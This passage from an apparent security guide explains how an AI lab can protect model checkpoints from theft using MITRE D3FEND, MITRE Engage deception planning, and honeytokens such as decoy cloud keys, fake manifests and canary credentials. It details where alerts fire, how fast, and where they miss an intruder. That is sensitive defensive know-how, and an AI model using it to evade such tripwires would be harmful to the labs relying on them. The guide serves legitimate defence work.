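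2. Assign each asset to a D3FEND artifact class, as narrow as the facts allow. The researcher's storage account is a Cloud User Account, which is one kind of User Account. MITRE offers an Artifact Extractor that picks out D3FEND artifacts from pasted text, so the team could start from an existing description of its systems and correct the results.

3. Attach the techniques that an intruder would probably use against each asset. Identifiers are safer than tactic names here, since MITRE split one tactic in two as recently as April.

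4. Read off the countermeasures that D3FEND relates to those techniques. The team can use the website or a SPARQL query. MITRE's *D3FEND API Documentation* also describes an interface through which programs can fetch the data, but it is an alpha version, so scripts that depend on it may need repairs.

5. Remove the countermeasures that do not fit. Some act on a system that the intruder would never touch, some come too late or too early in the attack, and some would stop the staff from working.

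6. Record the gaps and the reason for each. If D3FEND has no artifact for a technique, the team has to look for defences elsewhere. If the lab has chosen a countermeasure but not installed it, somebody needs to set a budget and a date.

For Valid Accounts (T1078), the fifth step removes five of the nine countermeasures that MITRE attaches to User Account and its subtypes. Domain Account Monitoring and Local Account Monitoring watch types of account that the intruder did not steal. Restore User Account Access and Unlock Account help the researcher get back to work after the lab has dealt with the theft. Change Default Password is irrelevant because the lab's storage accounts have no default passwords. That leaves Agent Authentication, Account Locking, User Account Permissions and Access Modeling. Access Modeling means mapping who can reach what, which the lab needs to do anyway before it can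 set permissions sensibly.

### The table for the example lab

The table below covers six techniques from the example theft, and ATT&CK still uses all six identifiers. The team assigned the artifact classes itself. The shortlists contain D3FEND countermeasures, some found through the links and others by browsing the catalogue.

| Technique | Artifact class | Shortlist | Chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
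| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Access Token | Credential Scrubbing (removing credentials from source code); Credential Rotation (replacing them regularly); Decoy Session Token | Decoy Session Token | The researcher needs her real token, and an intruder on her workstation could copy each replacement |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Cloud User Account | Agent Authentication; Account Locking; User Account Permissions | User Account Permissions | Permissions still limit an intruder whose stolen token has passed the login check |
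| Cloud Storage Object Discovery (T1619) | Cloud Storage | User Account Permissions; Resource Access Pattern Analysis (watching who opens what) | Resource Access Pattern Analysis | An evaluation researcher seldom needs to list all six stores in a few minutes |
| Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | None in D3FEND; the lab adds Model Checkpoint | File Encryption; Decoy File | Decoy File | Legitimate jobs read real checkpoints all day, but none should read a decoy |
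| Data Staged (T1074) | Archive File | Executable Allowlisting (running only approved programs); File Access Pattern Analysis (watching which files a program opens) | File Access Pattern Analysis | Machines with a route to the internet have no reason to handle a terabyte of weights |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Outbound Internet Encrypted Web Traffic | Outbound Traffic Filtering; Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis (comparing what a machine receives and sends) | Outbound Traffic Filtering | A filter can block the transfer at once, while the engineer on call needs 45 minutes |

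Some of the countermeasures that the lab did not choose are still worth keeping. Account Locking, for example, would be useful after an alert, but the team should check whether locking an account also cancels the tokens already issued to it. If it does not, the intruder can keep using the stolen token.

To counter discovery, the lab must choose between denial and deception. Removing the researcher's right to list the other five stores would make the checkpoints harder for an intruder to find, but it would also hide any decoys in those stores. The lab therefore keeps the listing right in place and monitors its use. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Cloud Storage Object Discovery* (2025) suggests looking for unusual accounts, unexpected regions and large numbers of listings in a short time. An intruder working from the researcher's own workstation would not trigger the first two checks, and six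 stores may be too few to trigger the third. An alert for any one account that lists all six would suit this lab better.

The team has to look outside D3FEND for T1530, because MITRE had still not linked the technique to an artifact in the September 2026 version of the site. It can use the ATT&CK log entries already described for the example theft. MITRE uses these to detect a spike in reads by a new user or role, followed by a transfer within a set time, such as ten minutes. The lab would have to change this rule, because its intruder uses an account that has existed for years, so a rule restricted to new users would miss the theft. A thief who takes 50 GB a day may also never cause a spike.

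The read events are still useful because an alert on a decoy checkpoint can use them without needing a spike or a time limit. MITRE's *Cloud Storage Access* (2021) names the equivalent events on several clouds, such as GetObject on Amazon's, Get Blob on Microsoft's and storage.objects.get on Google's. File Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but if the storage service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them, a thief using the stolen token gets the weights in usable form.

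MITRE's *Data Staged* advises that preventive controls can't easily stop staging, because it relies on ordinary features of the system. MITRE's *Detection of Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) recommends watching for files that arrive in temporary or public directories, compression programs and copying in batches. These signs are nearly worthless on a training cluster, where jobs save and copy huge files around the clock, but they are more useful on the few machines that can reach the internet. The team should also avoid relying on the contents of archives, because Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has staged data in password-protected archives that a defender can't read. The defender can still see the size of these archives.

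Outbound Traffic Filtering, in the last row, only covers data that leaves through the lab's own network, and the intruder may not need that network. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol*, the entry for technique T1048, notes that many cloud services let users download files directly through a web page or programming interface. With the stolen token, the intruder could do this from a rented computer outside the lab. The lab can block such downloads by setting the permissions in the second row to refuse the token when a request comes from outside its network. The table also needs separate rows for T1048 and for copying the weights directly into an outside account with the same cloud provider.

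### ATLAS techniques in D3FEND

The six techniques come from ATT&CK, although ATLAS seems the more natural source for an AI developer. D3FEND has included ATLAS techniques since version 1.3.0, and version 1.5.0 updated them to the June 2026 edition. Users can now search ATLAS on the site, view it as a matrix and request inferred countermeasures, as they can with ATT&CK. But D3FEND imports only each technique's name, identifier and description, with no links to artifacts.

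Two ATLAS techniques closely match steps in the example theft, AML.T0055 (*Unsecured Credentials*) and AML.T0012 (*Valid Accounts*). Neither has any artifacts in D3FEND, though their ATT&CK counterparts, T1552 and T1078, do. Unfortunately, the ATLAS versions describe the lab's situation better. *Valid Accounts* in ATLAS mentions keys to AI services and notes that a stolen account may give an intruder write access to AI artifacts in development or production. An intruder with that access could tamper with a model as well as steal it.

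Two empty entries are too few to show how much of ATLAS has links, but the change log suggests that they are typical. MITRE added ATLAS in the same release as SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, and the log lists new or improved links between SPARTA and D3FEND's artifacts in each of the three releases since. For ATLAS, it lists the newer edition and some changes to how the software handles ATLAS techniques, but no new artifact links.

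The team can read the ATLAS entry to understand how an attack would look at an AI developer, then look up its ATT&CK counterpart to find countermeasures. This works for stolen credentials and accounts, but the team has to choose defences by hand for attacks that exist only because the target is a model, such as sending a serving system many questions and training an imitation on its answers.

### Assets without a class

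D3FEND's artifacts have the same gap. The list that MITRE publishes contains hundreds of classes, including a satellite transponder and an electronic combination lock. It has none for a model, its weights, a checkpoint, a training job or an inference server (a machine that runs a model to answer users' requests). The change log for the latest two releases mentions none either. The nearest classes each leave out something important:

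- A checkpoint could be a File, a Binary Large Object or a Storage Snapshot. None of these distinguishes the lab's most valuable possession from a holiday photograph of the same format or size.
- A training job could be a Scheduled Job. That class suits a command that runs at a set time, such as a nightly backup, but a training job may run for weeks on thousands of processors with permission to read and write weights throughout.
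- An inference server could be a Web Application Server. The countermeasures for web software are relevant to it, but the class does not reflect the fact that the machine holds usable weights in memory.
- A decoy checkpoint could be a Decoy Artifact, which again covers any false object.

D3FEND covers hardware better, with a class for Graphics Processing Unit, the kind of chip that does most of the computing for AI models. It also has a class for cloud storage, but MITRE's *Cloud Storage* defines it in one line and shows no direct neighbours. D3FEND therefore records no direct relation between a store and the files in it, or between a store and the accounts that can open it.

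### Adding a checkpoint class

A team can fill such gaps in its own copy of the ontology. The example below adds two classes in Turtle, a text format for ontologies. As before, it leaves out the opening lines that define the abbreviations.

```
lab:ModelCheckpoint a owl:Class, owl:NamedIndividual ;
  rdfs:subClassOf d3f:File ;
  rdfs:label "Model Checkpoint" ;
  d3f:definition "A file that holds a model's weights at one point in training." .
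```

lab:CheckpointTheft a owl:Class, owl:NamedIndividual ;
  rdfs:subClassOf d3f:T1530 ;
  rdfs:label "Model Checkpoint from Cloud Storage" ;
  d3f:accesses lab:ModelCheckpoint .
```

The first block declares that a model checkpoint is a kind of file. The second creates a narrower version of T1530 in which the intruder reads a checkpoint, and the last line adds the artifact link that D3FEND lacks. Attaching this link to T1530 itself would be wrong, because most thefts from cloud storage involve customer records or other data. The prefix "lab" keeps the additions separate from MITRE's classes, so the team can update D3FEND without losing its own work.

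The team can now run the SPARQL query from the previous section with `lab:CheckpointTheft` in place of `d3f:T1528`. The query returns the countermeasures attached to File, including Decoy File and Content Modification. Content Modification is meant to make incoming files safe and would damage a model if the lab applied it to the weights.

The result depends mostly on the choice of parent class. If the team had made the checkpoint a kind of Cloud Storage instead, it would have inherited the countermeasures for file storage. With no parent class, it would have inherited nothing, and the query would have returned no countermeasures even though many in D3FEND apply to checkpoints.

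Training jobs and inference servers can have similar classes. An inference server might be a subclass of Web Application Server, with an added relation for the Model Checkpoint it contains. Anyone who prefers not to write Turtle can extend the ontology in CAD and export the result. The team should record which version of D3FEND it used, because MITRE sometimes changes names. Version 1.3.0, for example, changed how identifiers for D3FEND techniques are formed.

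MITRE also accepts additions from outsiders through D3FEND's public code repository. A lab could sensibly propose a general class for model checkpoints, which would help other developers without revealing anything about the lab's own defences.

### Common errors

The tools make it easy to mistake links for coverage. D3FEND can export results to ATT&CK Navigator, a program that colours in techniques on a chart. A manager who sees a coloured square for Valid Accounts may assume that the lab has dealt with that technique, but five of the nine countermeasures behind the square were no use against this intruder.

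Some mappings, unlike D3FEND's, grade how much a countermeasure helps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE, has scored the security features of commercial clouds against ATT&CK. Its *T1552 Unsecured Credentials Mappings* rates Amazon's service for managing encryption keys as "Minimal" because the service protects against only a minority of the ways in which credentials are exposed. It lists Amazon's service for storing secrets as relevant to credentials in applications and configuration files, but not to those that a user types in. These scores judge a product in general, so the lab would do well to add two columns to its own table for whether the countermeasure is in place and when testers last tried to get past it.

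The other common error is to choose too general a class. Suppose the team had filed the researcher's account under User Account and stopped there. The results would have included two countermeasures for monitoring accounts, and the team might have concluded that it could detect a thief using this one. Both apply only to other kinds of account, and D3FEND has none specifically for monitoring a Cloud User Account. The narrower class exposes that gap. (There is a partial exception. As MITRE's *Cloud Accounts* explains, some companies synchronise their cloud accounts with Windows Active Directory, which manages accounts on a company network. Domain Account Monitoring might then catch a suspicious login, but probably not the use of a token issued after a normal one.)

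General classes can also produce alerts that nobody could act on. D3FEND accurately links password-store theft to the operation Read File, but a training cluster reads files constantly, so a team monitoring Read File there would collect more records of its own jobs than it could review. It would learn more from monitoring the password store itself, or a single fake entry inside it.

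## Planning a deception operation with MITRE Engage

A fake entry in a password store is of little use unless defenders have decided who will receive the alert and what that person will do next. Engage is MITRE's method for making these decisions, which D3FEND does not cover.

### From Shield to Engage

MITRE's first framework for deception, Shield, came out in 2020. SC Media described it as more of a knowledge database than a planning aid. It listed techniques under eight tactics but didn't help defenders decide when to use them. Its terms also caused confusion, because ATT&CK already used "tactic" and "technique" to describe intruders' behaviour.

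MITRE released a trial version of Engage in 2021 and held focus groups with vendors, defenders and managers. It released version 1.0 in early 2022 and claimed that deception can halve the cost of a data breach. Engage kept much of Shield's information but concentrated on denial, deception and adversary engagement. MITRE renamed tactics "approaches" and techniques "activities". It also grouped the approaches under goals, so that defenders begin with the result they want, and added planning before the operation and analysis after it.

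Users still have to make the detailed choices themselves. Anubhav Arora of Fidelis Cybersecurity, which includes deception in its products, told SC Media that Engage gives no direct guidance on which techniques would best suit a particular situation.

### The matrix

MITRE's *The Engage Matrix* (2022) describes three levels. Goals are the results the defender wants, approaches are ways of working towards them, and activities are the concrete things the defender does. Every entry has an identifier, such as EAC0005 for the activity Lures. *MITRE Engage Framework*, DCG420's machine-readable copy of the data, lists five goals, nine approaches and 31 activities.

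| Goal | Approach | Purpose | Representative activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Plan | Tie the operation to a desired result | Operational Objective, Persona Creation, Storyboarding, Gating Criteria |
| Expose | Collect | Record what the intruder does | System Activity Monitoring, Network Monitoring |
| Expose | Detect | Turn those records into alerts | Lures, Network Analysis |
| Affect | Prevent | Stop all or part of the intruder's operation | Security Controls, Isolation |
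| Affect | Direct | Steer the intruder towards or away from something | Lures, Attack Vector Migration (for example, moving a malicious email into a false mailbox) |
| Affect | Disrupt | Make the intruder's work harder | Network Manipulation (for example, slowing a transfer), Software Manipulation |
| Elicit | Reassure | Make a false environment seem real | Pocket Litter, Burn-In |
| Elicit | Motivate | Encourage the intruder to act | Introduced Vulnerabilities |
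| Understand | Analyze | Learn from the results | After-Action Review, Threat Model |

Pocket litter is ordinary-looking material, such as documents, photographs and browsing history, that makes a machine seem to be in use. Burn-in means running the machine for a while so that it gathers such traces naturally. A lure may look like pocket litter, but the defender plants it to provoke a particular action. One activity can serve several approaches. For example, a lure might raise an alert in one operation and draw an intruder away from a weak system in another.

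Stoll's operation at LBL covered the three middle goals. The alarms on his SDI memos served the Expose goal, the noise he added to the line served Affect, and the false emails that reassured the intruder served Elicit.

MITRE restricts Affect to the defender's own network and rules out breaking into the intruder's machines. The effects can still spread beyond it, because an intruder who steals false data may use it to plan the next attack. An Elicit operation can start with one laptop, on which the defender runs the intruder's malware and studies the result. MITRE warns that a team will probably achieve little with a single laptop, although its own nine elicitation operations produced an average of 40 new pieces of intelligence each.

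### From an intruder's technique to an activity

Engage connects its three middle goals to ATT&CK. For a given ATT&CK technique, the mapping lists one or more pairs of a weakness that intruders expose by using the technique and an activity that exploits that weakness. Engage calls the weakness an "adversary vulnerability", although in computer security a vulnerability is usually a flaw in the defender's system.

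MITRE (2022) gives the example of Remote System Discovery (T1018), in which an intruder looks for other machines on a network. Intruders who do this "are vulnerable to collect, observe, or manipulate deceptive system artifacts or information", so they may find false machines. The corresponding Engage activity is Lures, which may cause them to reveal their behaviour, use more advanced tools or change how long they stay.

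The example lab's intruder searches cloud storage, and two of the weaknesses listed in DCG420's copy fit that search well. EAV0010 covers intruders who trigger a tripwire by interacting with a system's resources, for example by opening a false checkpoint. EAV0029 covers intruders who waste resources by moving massive data objects. A thief could waste hours copying a terabyte of false weights over a slow connection.

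MITRE argues that the mapping protects defenders from relying on guesses about intruders, whose culture and experience may differ from their own. This is only partly convincing, because the reports behind ATT&CK show that intruders search for machines, but not how often they fall for a lure when they do. Like D3FEND's links, the mapping is a good source of ideas, but the lab would still have to test them.

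### The ten steps

Engage also has a process for planning an operation. According to MITRE's *10-Step Process* (2022), it is based on a chapter by Barton Whaley in *The Art and Science of Military Deception* (2013). The first six steps are preparation, the seventh is the operation itself, and the last three are review:

1. Assess what you know about your adversaries and your own organisation.
2. Choose the operational objective.
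3. Decide how you want the intruder to react.
4. Decide what the intruder should perceive.
5. Choose the channels through which the intruder will perceive it.
6. Set the criteria for success and for stopping.
7. Run the operation.
8. Turn the raw data into usable intelligence.
9. Feed that intelligence back into the organisation's threat model (its account of who might attack it and how).
10. Analyse what succeeded and what failed.

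Suppose the example lab's security team wants to expose anyone searching for checkpoints. For the first step, the team already knows which files are most valuable and one likely way an attacker could get in. It decides to target an outsider using a researcher's stolen token. The token allows the outsider to list all six storage locations but read only the evaluation team's.

MITRE wants objectives to be specific and measurable. The team decides to plant a fake checkpoint of an unreleased model in the evaluation team's store. The fake checkpoint is a folder that includes a manifest, a short text file that lists the checkpoint's parts. The objective is to alert the engineer on call within one minute whenever anyone opens the manifest. The manifest is a better tripwire than the weights because a thief would probably read it first to find out which model the folder contains.

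For the third and fourth steps, Stanley Barr, Engage's chief scientist, recommends working backwards. According to Eidson's *MITRE Engage*, Barr starts with what the intruder should do, then works out what the intruder must think in order to do it, and finally what the intruder must see in order to think it. Here, the intruder should open the manifest. He will open it if he thinks the folder holds a valuable model, and he will think that if he sees a suitable name, size, date and owner.

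MITRE warns planners to consider what the intruder will do as well as what he will think. He might believe the false checkpoint is genuine and still ignore it because he has already found the real one. He might also list the store's contents without opening anything, in which case the manifest raises no alert. The lab therefore needs to keep its separate alert for any account that lists all six locations.

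### The persona and the decoy story

The team must then decide what to reveal and what to conceal. MITRE sorts this material into facts and fictions, which gives four combinations:

| | Reveal | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The evaluation team's real folder names and layout | The alert on the manifest |
| Fiction | The checkpoint of an unreleased model | A partly deleted message that mentions the model |

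A concealed fiction is something false that the intruder has to dig for. He may find it more believable because nobody appears to be showing it to him. This lab could still leave it out.

The folder also needs an owner. Engage calls an invented user a persona and recommends giving it a job, a few personality traits and a "pattern of life", meaning regular habits such as the hours it logs in. Keeping the persona active takes continuing work, but the lab can avoid most of it by inventing a contractor who tested models for three months and then left.

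The team can also base its decoy story on the contractor's departure. In the story, he copied an early checkpoint into the evaluation team's store to run some long tests, and nobody deleted it after his contract ended. This explains why the checkpoint is there and why no job ever reads it. A few old test results beside it would serve as pocket litter. The dates have to agree, because a folder newer than the contractor's last day would contradict the story.

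The fifth step is choosing channels. The intruder will see the folder in the storage listing and learn about the contractor from the files' owner and dates. The false items sit among real ones, which MITRE calls an integrated environment. For a long Elicit operation, MITRE recommends an isolated environment instead, to keep the intruder away from real assets.

Either an outsider or an insider might see through the story. An outsider who listed the store's contents last month may notice that a supposedly old folder has just appeared, and an employee may know that the evaluation team never had such a contractor. The lab's story is only realistic enough for outsiders. MITRE says that deceiving insiders takes much more realism, and a persona for a long insider operation may need a full name, a birthday and an online presence.

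MITRE argues that a good first impression makes people more likely to overlook later inconsistencies. It bases this on two known biases, which are anchoring on early information and favouring evidence that confirms a belief, but it presents no measurements of either in intruders. The argument also assumes that the intruder is human. Maretta Morovitz, who led Engage, has said that engagement can also work against autonomous attackers, because the defender can exploit the known difficulties of autonomous operations (Industrial Cyber, *New MITRE Engage mappings released for ATT&CK for ICS, ATT&CK for Mobile*).

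### Limits and conditions for stopping

In the sixth step, the team sets what Engage calls gating criteria, events that require it to pause or end the operation without further discussion. MITRE recommends involving technical staff, threat analysts, lawyers and managers in setting the criteria. If they wait to do this until an intruder is active, they may be tempted to keep watching a little longer. The rules of engagement then state what may happen in the environment and how staff must respond if somebody breaks a rule.

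MITRE's *Mission Essential Task List* (2022) lists an acceptable response time among the things to define in advance. At the example lab, waiting for the on-call engineer would be too slow. The stolen token can also read the real checkpoint in the evaluation team's store, and a thief with enough bandwidth could copy all of it before the engineer cut the connection. The team therefore has the storage service cancel the token automatically when someone opens the manifest. The team also has to test whether cancelling the token stops a transfer already under way.

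The lab's gating criteria could be short:

- Someone opens the manifest. The service cancels the token, the decoy operation ends, and the lab begins its normal response to a break-in.
- The same account has read a real checkpoint. The engineer blocks all outgoing transfers from that store without waiting to confirm a theft.
- The alert fails its daily test. The team suspends the operation and stops counting the folder as protection until the alert works again.
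- A real job starts using the false checkpoint. The team removes the folder before anyone relies on the test results.
- Six months pass. The team reviews the operation and decides whether to renew it.

Automatic cancellation will sometimes lock out a colleague who was merely curious, but this is much less harmful than losing a model. The lab will also learn little about an intruder, because he loses access almost at once. That is acceptable if the operation is meant only to expose him.

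### Running and reviewing the operation

MITRE describes eight roles for a full operation, from a team lead to a specialist who takes malware apart, but one person can hold several or all of them. The lab could manage with a lead who writes the rules, an administrator who builds the folder and the alert, and a tester who plays the intruder. The tester should start with only the researcher's access and report anything that looks suspicious.

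Alerts can go out by text message, email or a chat service, provided the intruder cannot read them. MITRE also recommends being able to turn off automatic link previews, because the team's chat program might otherwise open a malicious link that somebody has pasted in for discussion.

MITRE advises moving or changing a lure during the operation if an intruder ignores it. This is hard at the example lab, because an intruder who ignores the manifest may leave no other sign of his presence. Months without an alert could mean that nobody broke in, or that somebody did and went straight to the real checkpoint. MITRE expects long waits and suggests judging decoys by the quality of their alerts rather than the number. The lab can't do that for a decoy that has never raised an alert, so it has to rely on regular tests.

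After a real alert, the team would work out which account opened the manifest, from what address, and what else the account had listed or read. It would then search the logs of the other five stores for the same address. If the team traced the access to the tampered software package, it would add that route to its threat model. The final review should include timings, such as the number of seconds between the read and the cancellation.

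lopes.id's *Pragmatic Adversary Engagement Framework* praises Engage's gating criteria, its insistence on a decoy story and its after-action reviews. It says a team can absorb these ideas in a day, but that Engage is much harder to carry out as prescribed. The lab's plan avoids some of that difficulty by using only one folder, one inactive persona and one automatic response.

### Engage compared with D3FEND's Deceive branch

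The lab could use D3FEND to find out what kinds of decoy exist, settle on Decoy File, and then use Engage to plan the contractor, the alert and the cancellation. Some of their terms overlap:

| D3FEND | Nearest term in Engage | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy File, Decoy User Credential, Decoy Session Token | Lures or Pocket Litter | D3FEND classifies the object, Engage the defender's intention |
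| Decoy Persona | Personas | D3FEND means a false online identity; in Engage, the persona can also have habits and leave traces on a machine |
| Decoy Environment | Engagement Environment | Engage treats its design as part of planning |
| Integrated Honeynet | Integrated environment | Engage includes single false items on real machines |
| Standalone Honeynet | Isolated environment | Nearly the same |

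"Lure" is the easiest term to misread. D3FEND gives it as a synonym for any Decoy Object, which would include the contractor's old test results. In Engage, those results are pocket litter because the team does not expect anyone to react to them. "Isolation" can also mislead, because Isolate is one of D3FEND's seven tactics, but Isolation in Engage is an activity that can contain an intruder while the defender watches.

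Engage also includes activities that have no entry in D3FEND's Deceive branch, such as Burn-In and Introduced Vulnerabilities. Introducing a vulnerability means deliberately leaving a weakness for an intruder to exploit. A team that used only D3FEND would probably not consider doing this, and the example lab would be unwise to do it anywhere near the real checkpoints.

### Revisions since 2022

MITRE has revised Engage's data since 2022, but not the matrix. The matrix page gives its last update as 28 February 2022, and in July 2026 the home page still carried a 2022 copyright notice. MITRE's *Downloadable Data* dates the latest data, still under version 1.0, to 28 March 2024.

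The 2024 revision extended the mapping to ATT&CK's separate catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems. In DCG420's copy, the revision also changed three descriptions of intruders' weaknesses and added three more. One addition, EAV0030, nearly repeats an existing entry about intruders who waste effort on data they cannot open. All 31 activities still have their original dates.

Engage's planning method is probably still current, since a team still needs an objective and conditions for stopping. Its mapping from ATT&CK techniques to intruders' weaknesses and engagement activities is more likely to be out of date. ATT&CK has since split one of its tactics in two, and version 20 added techniques that involve AI more than two years after the latest Engage data. A lab that wants to plan around those techniques must work out the intruder's weakness and choose an activity itself.

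## Planting honeytokens and canary credentials

The false manifest in the evaluation team's store raises an alert only after the intruder has reached the checkpoints. A canary credential on the researcher's workstation can raise an alert two steps earlier, if the intruder tries to use it.

### How the alerts work

A cloud key with no permissions is probably the most useful kind for this lab. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, by Bourke and Grzelak, describes a system that the software company Atlassian built to issue such keys on Amazon's cloud. Amazon recognises the key, refuses every request made with it and records the attempt in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. A small program searches the log for decoy keys and alerts the defender when it finds one. The alert gives the intruder's internet address, the software he used and the action he attempted, such as listing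 storage. If the lab plants each key in only one place, the alert also shows where the intruder found it.

CloudTrail logs usually take a few minutes to arrive. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay for a week of events in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with very little activity, nearly every event took five minutes, so a lab that keeps its decoy keys in a separate, otherwise empty account should plan for a delay of that length. The delay can be longer for ready-made keys from Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives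 a range of 2 to 30 minutes.

A thief needs 13 minutes to copy the checkpoint over the lab's faster line, and even five minutes is a large part of that. This alert should therefore cancel the researcher's real token automatically, as the manifest's alert does.

A decoy account sits in the identity system, which checks everyone's logins. Administrators can tag such an account in Microsoft's Defender for Identity so that any authentication with it triggers an alert. Swift (2023), in *Deceptive defense*, lists separate alerts for looking the account up in the directory, changing its attributes and changing its group memberships. A lookup may give the earliest warning, but ordinary administration software also looks accounts up. Palo Alto Networks' *Authentication attempt by a honey user* describes a similar alert for cloud identity services such as Okta, triggered by a single login attempt.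 The company advises checking whether the same address has tried other accounts, since some of those may be real. The lab would have to use a test login to measure how quickly these alerts arrive.

Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a tool that adds decoy storage buckets, database tables and secrets to a customer's own Amazon account. The decoy secrets sit in a secrets store, a service from which programs fetch passwords and keys. When someone accesses a decoy, a filter in the account forwards the CloudTrail event to Thinkst, which sends an email. This route doesn't use the log files that Cox timed, so the lab needs to take its own timings here too. A decoy secret costs $0.40 a month.

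An alert on a decoy key shows where the intruder has been, while an alert on a decoy secret shows which real account he is using now, because he needs a working account to read the secret. The lab can learn both by storing a decoy key inside the decoy secret.

Defenders can put beacons in documents. The one in Thinkst's *MS Word Token* alerts them when someone opens the file in Microsoft Office on Windows or a Mac. A PDF can instead make the reader's software look up a unique internet name. NVISO's *PDF URIs* (2016) reports that Adobe Reader sent the lookup before the user clicked anything in the warning it displayed. The defender receives the lookup from a name server rather than the reader's machine, so it gives only a rough idea of where the document is. If a thief opens the file offline, the beacon may send nothing. Beacons are more useful in planning documents on a shared drive than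 on a training cluster, where nobody opens Word files. Beacons that report from someone else's computer also raise legal questions.

### Where to plant them

In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser recommends planting honeytokens where attackers expect to find something valuable but legitimate users rarely look. *Canary tokens* (2025), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, lists similar places. The table adapts their suggestions to the example lab and adds notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and experiment trackers (services that record the settings and results of training runs).

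| Place | Decoy | Innocent cause of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's workstation | A "backup" profile in the file that holds her real cloud keys | She selects the wrong profile |
| Notebook | A key in an old evaluation notebook | A colleague runs the whole notebook again |
| Experiment tracker | A storage address and key in the settings of a finished run | A script reuses the old settings |
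| Job configuration | A key in a setting that the job never reads | A program tests every setting it finds |
| Build system | A key among the secrets that automated tests can use | The lab's own search for exposed secrets |
| Agent tool configuration | A disabled entry for a false tool server | Someone enables the entry |

The decoy for agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A configuration file lists the servers that an agent may use. Zeltser adds a disabled entry that points to a beacon address. Because the entry is disabled, the owner's agent never connects to the address, but an intruder who reads the file might.

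Grafana Labs plants one shared decoy key in all its GitHub repositories and a unique one in each. Use of the shared key shows that someone has broken into at least one repository, and use of a unique key shows which one. The example lab could likewise plant one key across all its teams and a different one in each. It should also give the keys names that appeal to a weight thief, who will care more about a key to "eval-checkpoints" than one to the payroll.

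### What happened to planted keys

Grafana Labs has published an unusually detailed account of a decoy key exposing an attacker. On 26 April 2025 the attacker exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated GitHub workflows, stole a set of secrets, and ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for keys and tests whether they work. TruffleHog tested the decoy by looking up its owner with Amazon, which was enough to trigger an alert. The alert revealed the entry point, and the company says it contained the intrusion within minutes. The attacker deleted the workflow records on GitHub to hide the break-in, but the alert had already gone out through a separate system.

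The same company fared worse a year later. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code leaked credentials from the company's build machines on 11 May 2026. Staff replaced all but one, which they had missed. On 14 May someone began using it to copy all the company's repositories, and the security team learned of this about 43 hours later from a ransom demand. The review does not mention canary tokens, so it is not evidence that they failed. But a thief with one working credential, like the example lab's intruder, can copy a great deal without trying a false one.

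To measure how often people use the keys they find, Bourke and Grzelak posted new keys on two public websites every half hour for about a week. On a code-sharing site, 82% of the keys were used, always about 30 minutes after they appeared, which suggests automated searching. On a text-sharing site, each post got about 60 views within minutes, but only 9% of the keys were used during the week, after delays of 12 to about 48 hours. Most of the keys on that site were therefore seen without raising an alert.

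Some intruders do act on what they read. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) reports two experiments with decoy storage buckets. Buckets with company names were the most likely to attract scanning and abuse. In eight cases, someone followed the login instructions in a bucket exactly and tried to get into the server they described. Both experiments used bait on the public internet, as the early honeynets did, so they provide little evidence about a thief who wants one lab's weights.

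### Making a credential believable

Swift prefers old accounts to new ones, because an old account has a login history and group memberships that are tedious to fake. The lab could keep the account of a researcher who has left, reset its password, and remove its access to anything real. Swift also suggests renaming such accounts to something that stands out, such as "Backup Administrator". At the example lab this would make the history less convincing, since an evaluation researcher's past looks odd on an administrator's account. For a fake password list, Swift recommends reusing an existing spreadsheet with an old creation date.

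Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tried to measure how much company-specific detail helps make decoy credentials believable. The PHANTOM program put an invented company's domain, service names and naming habits into eight types of credential. On a scale from 0 to 1, 32 of these credentials scored 0.778 for believability, against 0.576 for 32 made from generic templates. Both sets scored nearly the same for correct format, and most of the difference came from how well the credentials fitted the company.

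However, no person judged these credentials. Software calculated every score, even the one for "human acceptance", which rewarded the kind of company-specific terms that PHANTOM inserts. The totals also don't match the paper's own component averages and weights, which would give about 0.83 and 0.43. PHANTOM is a helpful list of details to get right, but it does not show that intruders notice them.

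Decoys may not need to imitate the names of real assets. Thinkst's tool imitates the names of a customer's assets, but the company says in a footnote that it doesn't consider this a requirement for decoys in general. The attacker at Grafana Labs ran a program that tested the keys, so a convincing name probably made little difference. A convincing name matters more when an intruder reads a file and chooses which key to try.

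### Writing honeytokens with language models

A language model can write the text around a decoy cloud key, such as comments and neighbouring settings, but the provider has to issue the key itself for its use to appear in the lab's log.

In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked language models for seven kinds of honeytoken and tested 210 prompts. Their best numerical result was for honeywords, false passwords that a system stores beside each user's real one. They gave GPT-3.5 personal details from 1,000 accounts in a leaked database and hid each real password among 19 that the model had written. In a scaled-down attack, where random guessing would succeed 5% of the time, a guessing program picked out the real password 15.15% of the time, compared with at least 29.29% for honeywords made by an older method.

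Settings files are more useful to the example lab, but the results for them were uneven. Reviewers rated the credibility of GPT-3.5's settings files as bad, while GPT-4 and Gemini would not produce a false user database. Newer models have long since replaced these and may not have the same weaknesses. The researchers did not test any of the honeytokens on real attackers. They also warned that models repeat patterns, so an intruder who identifies one decoy could recognise the whole batch.

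Thinkst's tool sends asset names to Google's Gemini to get similar ones. An AI developer can do this work with a model on its own machines, which avoids sharing the names with an outside company. The developer should restrict access to the prompts and outputs, because together they amount to a list of its decoys.

### Upkeep

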